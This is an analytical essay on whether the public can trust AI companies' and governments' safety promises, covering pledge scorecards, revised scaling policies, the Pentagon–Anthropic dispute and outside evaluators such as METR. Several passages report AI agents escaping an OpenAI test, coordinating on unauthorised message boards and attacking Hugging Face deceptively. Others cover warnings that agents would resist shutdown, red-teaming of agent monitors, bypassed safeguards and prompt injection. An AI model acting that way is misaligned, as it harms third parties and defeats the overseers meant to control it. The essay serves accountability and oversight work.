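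These surveys don't show whether a label makes people safer. Suppose 400 of every 1,000 people would use a product without a seal, and it harms 2 percent of its users, or eight people. If a seal leads another 200 to use it and the product stays the same, the product will harm 12 people. The inspection behind the seal would have to cut the rate of harm by a third to keep the number at eight. A seal that attracts users without making the product safer therefore exposes more people to harm, though the extra users also get the product's benefits.

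Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011) compared websites that carried a privacy seal from a company called TRUSTe with sites that didn't, and found that the certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy. TRUSTe did little checking, so a dishonest site could get the seal as easily as an honest one and had more to gain from it. A survey of visitors might still have found that the seal was a success. To find out whether a seal on AI helps, researchers would have to put it on good and bad systems and test whether people became better at telling them apart.

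### What acceptance can and cannot settle

Legitimacy in the descriptive sense means that people accept a deployment, and surveys are the natural evidence for it. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, asked 2,000 American adults in spring 2025 whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. More than half of those who chose one of the arrangements on offer picked a multinational or a public-private partnership. This is surprising, because 72 percent had rated the importance of American leadership in AI at six or more out of ten. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for stricter control of AI, technology companies came fourth among the bodies Americans thought should decide how advanced AI develops, behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent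 scientific organisations.

But the most common answer in Sargent and colleagues' survey was "none of the above", which they interpret as having no opinion. Many Americans therefore want somebody to oversee AI but haven't decided who. In Gillespie and colleagues' survey, the 72 percent worldwide who accept AI's use must include many who don't trust it, and some of them may accept it only because they see no way to stop it.

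A poll is much weaker evidence of legitimacy in the normative sense, meaning a right to deploy that people have reason to accept. If 90 percent of a town accepted a factory that poisoned the other 10 percent, the victims would still have good reason to object. People can also accept something because nobody has told them what is wrong with it, as PIP's patients did.

Pollsters choose respondents to represent a population, but that doesn't give them the authority to decide for it. Most respondents answer in a few seconds, without hearing opposing arguments. By contrast, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, appointed residents to review genetic research, and they heard months of testimony before deciding. A finding that nine in ten people want independent review is a good reason for legislators to consider the question, but it doesn't authorize anyone to release a system, and it can't show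 that the review would catch the faults people are worried about.

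## What AI companies and governments have asked the public to take on their word

Most people want someone independent to check powerful AI before its release, but so far they have mostly had to rely on promises. Companies have promised to test their models, guard them against theft and stop if the danger became too great. Governments have asked people to trust that officials are reviewing the models properly. Enough time has passed to compare some of these promises with what happened next.

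### Scoring the White House commitments

In 2023 the White House announced eight voluntary commitments on AI safety, security and public trust. Seven companies signed in July, eight more in September, and Apple a year later. Among other things, they promised to attack their own models to find weaknesses, to share information about risks, and to protect their model weights, the numbers that a thief could copy to run a trained model.

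The White House didn't appoint anyone to check whether AI companies kept their voluntary commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in documents each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on about three quarters of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest. OpenAI satisfied 25 of the 30 items, or 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 percent and Google with 77 percent. Apple came last with 13 percent, and the average was a little over 50 percent.

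The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government. Some of the high scores mean little. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-made sound and images, many of them because they didn't make any. All 16 reported what their models could do, but this also serves as marketing.

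A company could keep a commitment and still score zero, because only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company that guards its model weights well has good reason not to describe how. A point is also weak evidence that a company kept its word. Meta earned one for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some of the abuse. Since all the evidence came from the companies, the scores can't verify their conduct, but they do show that outsiders had no adequate evidence either way for nearly half of what the average company had promised.

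### Rules the companies wrote for themselves

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks defining intolerable levels of risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below those levels. By 2025, eight of the 20 had published no framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

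Publishing a framework didn't guarantee that a company would follow it. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes cases collected by the Midas Project, a watchdog group. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a certain honesty test. A week later it released one that had lied 71.9 percent of the time, and said the rule didn't apply because the model was for writing code. In February 2026 OpenAI classified a new coding model as highly capable in cybersecurity, which seemed to require safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. OpenAI said that its framework was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. Two outside analysts found the wording clear, but no independent body could settle the matter before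 the release.

These examples come from a critic of the companies, but readers can check them by comparing the frameworks with the releases. The grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) involve more judgement. Seven reviewers assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to early June. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several of the reviewers share the institute's concerns about AI risk. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that let anyone download and inspect their models. The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous, and this finding depends much less on the reviewers' opinions.

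Readers who rely on a company's own account of its revisions can easily miss important changes. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of seven companies' frameworks. For the eight revisions that came with some explanation, readers couldn't have identified 64 percent of the important changes from that explanation, because the company either left the change out or mentioned only the general topic. Companies were less likely to disclose changes that weakened commitments than changes that strengthened them. Three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them, though the share drops to just under half if new commitments are also counted as changes. Zhu used Anthropic's Claude models for much of the classification and for all the independent checks of it, so human coders might get somewhat different figures.

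### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It listed dangerous abilities a model might acquire, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards each would require. If the safeguards weren't ready in time, Anthropic would stop developing and deploying the model.

On 24 February 2026 the company dropped that commitment. It kept its existing safeguards but turned many of the stricter ones, meant for more capable models, into recommendations for the whole industry. It promised instead to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and a list of safety goals that it describes as non-binding.

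Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, tests had been less conclusive than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Second, it had hoped that warning signs would persuade governments to act, but governments had become more interested in competitiveness. Third, it couldn't achieve some of the strictest safeguards alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting model weights from the most capable states is "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that if it stopped while its competitors continued, less careful companies would take the lead.

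Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, gave the further reason that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", according to Gallagher. He doesn't believe this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. But any company that writes its own stopping rule will feel it, because the company's own employees interpret the test and the company would lose money if the model failed the test. The credit raters in Bolton and colleagues' economic model have a similar incentive.

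The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word when it dropped a safety pledge, and that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. But the pledge had been weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that a footnote let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of danger without equivalent ones. Anthropic gave people the impression that the pledge was binding and didn't correct them. Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first, then decided that openly dropping a promise was better than keeping one the company wouldn't honour. They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its reports, with outside review only in narrow circumstances.

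In November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, launched *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while racing to build AI that can improve itself, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The signatories include the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Constantin (2026) notes in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that they also include people who want AI built as fast as possible. A group this varied is unlikely to share a single bias, but most of them have no special knowledge of how Anthropic works, and a few have founded other AI companies.

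The statement accuses Anthropic, among other things, of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". That is unfair about the biggest change, which the company announced and explained at length on the day it took effect, but the charge has more merit on the details. Zhu counted 86 important changes in that revision, and a reader couldn't have identified 58 of them from Anthropic's explanation. The company usually publishes a marked-up copy that shows every edit, but it didn't for this revision, its largest.

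### The candour dispute at OpenAI

OpenAI once had a board whose main job was to make sure that the company kept its promises. The directors of its parent nonprofit could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission instead of to investors. They dismissed him on 17 November 2023, saying, without giving examples, that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Almost all the staff threatened to quit, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving the board.

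In March 2024, OpenAI's reconstituted board accepted the findings of a review by the law firm WilmerHale into the firing of Sam Altman. OpenAI published a summary of the review but not the full report. According to the summary, the old board fired Altman because of a breakdown of trust, not out of concern about the safety of OpenAI's products. The summary also said that the old board had acted within its authority, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

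On a podcast that May, Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had several times given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who had voted for the dismissal and then regretted it, testified in October 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Much of his material had come from one colleague, and he hadn't checked some of it with the people involved.

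The testimony established what the directors had been told, but not whether it was true. Musk's suit was about OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins, so its outcome didn't depend on whether Altman had been candid with the board. If Toner is right, the directors had the same problem they were supposed to solve for everyone else, because they relied on Altman for information while overseeing him. They then asked the staff and the public to accept a serious accusation without evidence, and hardly any of them accepted it.

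### The case for relying on developers

Despite this record, there are reasons to rely on the companies. They know things outsiders don't, including how they trained a model, what it did in unpublished tests and which safeguards failed. Gallagher accepts that it was reasonable at first to let them take the lead, because they understood the systems best and legislation couldn't keep pace. An outsider with a poor test may miss a danger that an engineer has noticed after months of work on the model. These are reasons to trust the companies' competence, but people who doubt them usually worry more about their incentives.

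When a company gives up revenue or part of its lead, that is some evidence of its intentions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, says that his company has often done both for its mission. His latest example, which StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, is a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model acts as its developers intend). Leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, he writes, so a company three months ahead would be giving up about half its lead. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic did this even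 though it had dropped its promise to pause nine months earlier.

How much Anthropic's delay in starting training reveals depends on whether a careless company would have done the same. A delay sets careful and careless companies back by about the same amount of time, and a careless one might accept it to repair its reputation or because it wasn't ready to start. Amodei announced the delay 12 days after the Center for AI Safety's statement, but Anthropic had also just acquired shareholders who might not welcome it. Outsiders have only the company's word for when training would otherwise have begun and why it didn't. They can more easily confirm a loss imposed by another party, such as the one Anthropic suffered earlier in the year when it refused the Pentagon's terms.

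Amodei argues that one careful company can push others to be more careful, which he calls the "Race to the Top". If Anthropic publishes a safety technique, competitors can copy it, and if good engineers prefer a company with responsible practices, competitors have to adopt those practices to hire them. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then almost always become more interested in that practice. He admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

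There is some evidence that AI companies copy each other's safety commitments. Within months of Anthropic's first framework, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar ones, and eleven companies eventually followed. But companies can also copy a retreat. Williams and Freund worried in early 2026 that competitors would use Anthropic's change to excuse their own, and by June all four companies named in the safety index had weakened their pledges. Anthropic can't be responsible for all of that, since OpenAI had already allowed itself in April 2025 to relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable ones. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme also shows that companies can sign up to good practice without doing better than those that don't. Competition for staff seems most likely to spread practices that are cheap or that recruits can see, and a long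 pause is expensive and unattractive to most ambitious engineers.

Amodei opposes a general pause, but he writes that if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, "we would stop". This is also a promise to pause, but it depends on the company's own belief, which gives outsiders less to check than the thresholds Anthropic gave up.

### Karpf's objection

Amodei's first essay on slowing down, in September 2026, proposed that companies let outside evaluators work alongside their staff, that industry and democratic governments jointly control the pace of development, and that the United States coordinate with China. The political communication scholar David Karpf replied in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that these proposals left open the most important question, which is who should have the power to set the pace. His answer is that it shouldn't be the executives.

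Karpf thinks Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes, but puts commercial ambition first, since Anthropic went ahead with its plans to sell shares. In his view, all the proposals benefit Anthropic, and the company can revise any that become inconvenient. He notes that banks have supervisors on their premises because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also wants existing regulators, such as the Federal Trade Commission, to hold AI companies liable for the harm their products cause.

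The February revision supports Karpf's claim that a voluntary rule lasts only as long as the company finds it tolerable. His point about who benefits is weaker, because a rule that suits Anthropic might still be good for everyone else. In his November essay, Amodei partly answers Karpf by outlining legislation, which a company couldn't revise on its own. Karpf would probably reply that the industry shouldn't design its own regulation either. But a legislature that listened to nobody in the industry would know very little about what it was regulating. Lawmakers can take the companies' advice and still make the decision themselves, and they can keep the power to penalise a company that ignores it.

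Even a perfectly honest chief executive would face a separate problem of legitimacy, because the people who will live with the results didn't choose Amodei or Altman and can't remove them.

### An unpublished government framework

The US government has also asked the public for trust. On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to write a framework for reviewing the most capable AI models up to 30 days before their release. In August the administration showed a draft to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, but said it had no plans to publish it, as Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’*. The framework is voluntary, but companies have reason to take the government's requests seriously, because in June, before the framework existed, it used export controls to force two of Anthropic's models off the market until the company improved their security.

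Twenty-eight organisations, from the progressive Center for American Progress to the conservative Americans for Prosperity, asked in September for the framework's release. In their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they accepted that officials may need to withhold some parts for security reasons, but argued that sharing the document only with large companies could help those companies shape the rules and put smaller rivals at a disadvantage. The administration was still refusing to release it in November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

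Secrecy can make a test better, because predictable tests are easier to cheat on, as Volkswagen did with emissions tests. But the companies under review have already seen this framework, so keeping it from the public does little to stop those companies from preparing for the test. Secrecy may still keep useful details from foreign governments and criminals, but that wouldn't justify hiding who makes the decision or what happens to a model that fails.

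Without the framework, outsiders can't judge what a favourable review means. A pass is weak evidence that a model is safe if the test misses most unsafe models, and the public doesn't know how good the government's tests are.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic asked for assurances that this wouldn't include autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Officials said they had no wish to use it for either, but refused to let a supplier restrict them. Anthropic wouldn't rely on that statement and lost the contract. The Pentagon also designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally associated with suppliers that a foreign adversary might control.

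The Pentagon didn't trust Anthropic either. It argued that the company's ability to influence its models was dangerous in itself, no matter how the company said it would use that ability.

Courts have split over the designations, which the government made under two different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other 2–1, accepting the argument about Anthropic's influence over its models. In October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Neither ruling shows whether the Pentagon would have kept to its stated intentions, or whether Anthropic would ever have interfered with a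 military system.

Both sides may have been sincere, but a promise to obey the law protects only as much as the law does, and both the law and the officials who interpret it can change. Anthropic could confirm how the military uses Claude only by observing operations that the military has good reason to keep secret, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman describe in arms control. According to the Future of Life Institute, an interviewer asked Amodei about Claude's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said that he didn't know how the military had used the system, but that the use didn't violate Anthropic's limits because a human had made the final decision. Presumably he had to take the military's word that a human had made it.

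## Outside checks of AI companies so far

AI companies have let a few outsiders check some of what they say. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has done much of this work, testing the most capable AI models and studying whether companies could lose control of them. The British and American governments also have testing institutes. In December 2026, six large companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The value of these checks depends on who chose the checkers, who paid them, what they could see and what they could publish.

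### The investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke out of an OpenAI test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI agreed to let three outsiders study what the agents had done: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and OpenAI's own report both came out on 26 August.

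The investigators found that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack, not just the one or two that people had thought were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI used the findings in its own report, and Amodei cited them a few weeks later in his first essay on slowing down.

METR took no payment from OpenAI. Its team had planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises, but the first data had gaps, and OpenAI invited the team back twice. The team spent six days there in all, according to the report as reproduced by beSpacific (2026). OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including their unedited reasoning.

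OpenAI's agreement with the team also limited the investigation to how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the report. It didn't cover OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the quality of the company's own investigation or its plans to prevent another attack. The investigators looked almost entirely at 7 to 13 July, which OpenAI had defined as the incident period. But OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and that the breach of its own systems continued after 13 July. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and didn't confirm what it says.

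They also couldn't question the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. To read all the transcripts in six days, each of the three investigators would have had to get through about 72 long ones a day and do nothing else, so they relied on OpenAI's models instead. They mainly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the attack. In one case, one model's analysis didn't make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive, and a second model's output then suggested that the first had exaggerated the problem. The investigators found no evidence that either model did this on purpose. OpenAI paid for the computing, which would have cost an ordinary customer about $400,000.

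Several of these details come from a LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, where some readers were angry about the terms. One argued that no other industry would call the report independent, since OpenAI could redact it and could refuse to invite its authors back. METR says that, apart from the redactions marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, but this doesn't address the questions nobody was allowed to ask.

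OpenAI supplied the transcripts, so readers have to trust that it didn't leave out the worst ones. They have some reason to, because a company that wanted to use the investigators to limit the damage probably wouldn't have given them evidence of 700 attackers when people believed there had been two. The report is good evidence of what the agents did that week, but it contains very little information about whether OpenAI has fixed the problem.

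### METR's other work inside companies

Early in 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to watch its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. In October METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, which also found new weaknesses. A company can fix such flaws whether or not anyone publishes them, so it has a selfish reason to allow the tests. The public learns less, because a list of weaknesses shows that the defences were imperfect but not how many weaknesses the tester missed.

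For METR's first Frontier Risk Report, which was broader, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test models they were using internally and review unpublished evidence about whether AI agents could cause harm inside the company. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argued that evaluators should assess a whole company like this at regular intervals, instead of one model when it goes on sale. It also warned that in the coming months agents would become considerably better at acting against a company's wishes and resisting shutdown. The attack on Hugging Face began the following month, and most of it came from an internal model that a test on release day wouldn't have covered.

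The terms of METR's work have varied a great deal:

| Work | What METR could see | What the company could hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, 2025 | Sensitive information, under a confidentiality agreement | OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report |
| Review of Anthropic's February 2026 report on risks from automated research | Five passages cut from the public version, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions | METR's review contains no specific redactions that Anthropic asked for |
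| Frontier Risk Report, 2026 | Internal models with their reasoning, and unpublished evidence | Each company approved which of its unpublished evidence appeared |
| Assessment of AI-assisted research at Anthropic, October 2026 | Extensive unpublished data, including a private version of a risk report | Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public |

The first row is the worst case. METR said at the time that none of the other reports on its website had needed that kind of approval. A company's press office may have asked for no changes, but readers can't tell. METR was right to state the condition at the top of the report.

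### Government testers

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Taxpayers fund both, so neither needs money from AI companies, but both have relied on those companies for access to models before release.

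In 2024 the two institutes jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. The American testers used publicly known tricks to get around its built-in safeguards, and most of them worked. The institutes had no power to stop the release, and they published their findings about four weeks after it.

Their tests have led to fixes. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that together could have let an attacker take control of a user's session. OpenAI said it had fixed them within one business day. The British institute had sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the company's safeguards against biological misuse. This account comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in showing that voluntary cooperation works. Its *A blueprint for a federal framework* also lists partnership with CAISI among the building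 blocks of regulation that America already has.

CAISI can test models that anyone can download without the developer's permission, and the developer can't redact the findings. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. But the US government wants American companies to win this market, and its Commerce Secretary used the results to promote them, so CAISI is independent of DeepSeek but not disinterested in the result.

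Limited funding restricts what the institutes can do. The IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that Congress give CAISI at least $84 million a year. METR secured about $71 million in funding commitments in six months, though these may cover several years of work.

### Embedded evaluators

A three-week visit gives evaluators little time to learn how a company works, and they see nothing after they leave. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic in September to having embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with continuing, employee-like access. Their job is to verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains models and the finished models. Amodei also called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies.

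Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that the first team, from METR, had started. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological threats, and the consulting firm Accenture, and has had early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

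Anthropic says that evaluators should be expert and independent, meaning that they don't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture does not clearly meet that standard, because in December 2025 it formed a joint business group with Anthropic to help large companies adopt Claude. This gives it a commercial reason to want Claude to look safe. Its work may still be honest, but readers of its findings should know about the partnership.

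Amodei cites the precedent of banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. But as Karpf pointed out, banks have to accept these supervisors and can face heavy fines. METR can't fine anyone, and Anthropic can end the arrangement. METR does have the advantage of publishing its findings, whereas most of what supervisors conclude about a particular bank stays confidential.

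### Capture and redaction

In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reports two critics' views of Amodei's plan. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, expects that evaluators who have a desk at the company and are invited to Friday drinks will befriend the staff and then find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture."

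Banking history gives them some support. In 2009 a review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors were too deferential to the banks they oversaw. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on a set of trades, although one regulator alone had about 65 examiners stationed at the bank.

But Chiodo also says that auditors most need access to people, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. Evaluators can't talk to engineers every day without getting to know them, so the access he wants brings some risk of capture. The usual remedy is to rotate the staff, as bank regulators do, but then each replacement has to learn about the company from scratch. Another is to let people who have never met the engineers look at the same evidence, but that depends on how much of it the evaluators can publish.

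Anthropic keeps the right to redact information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, though Amodei says it can't remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Chiodo says that a company that reserves a right to redact in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". This goes too far, since some of what evaluators see would be useful to thieves, and attackers target evaluators too. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public AI models and later probed its systems, though it believes they got nothing sensitive. Edwards makes the more serious objection that redactions will be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". The rule against removing unfavourable findings does little good if Anthropic can redact most of the evidence for them as proprietary.

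Three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they were meant to protect.

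In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. So Amodei's promise held on this occasion, and Anthropic would probably have worded the second finding differently if it had controlled the whole text.

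Readers can't check METR's reasoning. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both quite uncertain about it. A second opinion is most valuable when the evidence is this unclear. In September, writing in her own name, Cotra argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outsiders should have to trust only that evaluators aren't lying, and should be able to judge the difficult scientific questions for themselves. She thought that the Hugging Face report had come close to this, so that a careful reader's interpretation would be about as good as hers. That isn't true of the November assessment, which replaces the public's trust in Anthropic with trust in METR. This is still an improvement, since METR has less to gain from a reassuring answer, but nobody outside can repeat the work.

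Cotra also doubts the whole idea of verifying what companies say, because they haven't said anything precise enough to verify. An auditor can confirm that a company ran a test on a certain date, but not that its "models are well aligned", because no settled method exists for measuring that. She would rather have outsiders produce new evidence, as scientists do, than check the companies' statements. She works at METR, and this approach suits its strengths, but the failures of auditing elsewhere suggest that she is right. TÜV's auditors, for example, spent years confirming that the implant maker PIP had the correct procedures.

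### The dispute over independence

METR says it doesn't take funding from frontier AI companies. This is an important point in its favour, because auditors in Gujarat routinely reported false readings when their clients chose and paid them. But METR still depends on Anthropic and OpenAI for access, which either company could withdraw without giving a reason. Losing access to both would make METR much less useful to donors.

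The critics mostly worry about personal ties. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that a lead investigator of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee also left to work at METR. Companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked in frontier labs are well suited to evaluating their models.

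That reply explains the ties, but other professions with the same problem have made rules about it. American law, for example, bars an accounting firm from auditing a company whose chief executive or chief financial officer worked on the firm's audit of that company within the previous year. AI evaluation has no such rule. METR relies on disclosure and has been frank. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw. Disclosure warns the reader but does little about the kind of bias that Moore and colleagues found in auditors who believed they were being fair.

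Gyges fears that METR will be too gentle with Anthropic. Other critics worry that some evaluators are too ready to see danger because of their connections with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has long warned of catastrophe from AI. An evaluator could have both biases, exaggerating the danger of AI in general while going easy on a company run by its friends. The best protection is to have several evaluators with different loyalties examine the same evidence. For example, a government tester, a METR team and a sceptical academic would be unlikely to share all their blind spots.

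Gyges also argues that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Both points are hard to dispute. Chiodo wants an audit team to match the developers role for role, which six people can't do in a company with thousands of employees. Gyges also says the plan looks like an attempt to evade oversight. This is less fair to Amodei, who asked governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory, which a company trying to evade oversight would have little reason to do.

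### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the term Trump now prefers to AI. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that the text asks of companies that train and deploy frontier models:

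- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts

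The design is sensible and resembles the way large companies oversee the auditing of their accounts. Many people at Boeing knew about the problems with the 737 MAX, and a board committee that heard directly from an outside evaluator might have learned of them. But the accord gives its committee a weaker role than the law gives the committee of independent directors at a company listed on an American stock exchange, which appoints and pays the auditor as well as receiving its reports.

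The accord creates no new regulatory requirements and sets no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves, though the text leaves open the possibility that the measures might one day become law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. A company that broke the accord would mainly risk embarrassment and the president's anger. That anger could be a serious risk, since his administration forced two of Anthropic's models off the market in June, but a president can be angry for reasons unrelated to safety.

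Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could hire a demanding evaluator and another could hire the firm that designed its controls, and both would have met their commitments. Desai is an interested party, because Schellman sells accredited AI assurance and would gain customers from the qualifications she proposes, but the gap is real. The accord also uses "auditor" and "evaluator" interchangeably, although they do different jobs.

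The September text had no dates. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force in early December. By 31 December 2026, each of the six, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, is to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. The pledges are still voluntary and set no deadline for completing an audit, so a company can meet the auditor requirement in December by signing a contract.

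## Technical studies of what can be verified about AI

The auditors and evaluators that AI companies are hiring need methods as well as access. An almost perfect method exists for checking mathematical claims, and in November 2026 mathematicians used it on a proof too long for anyone to read.

### A proof that needed no trust in its makers

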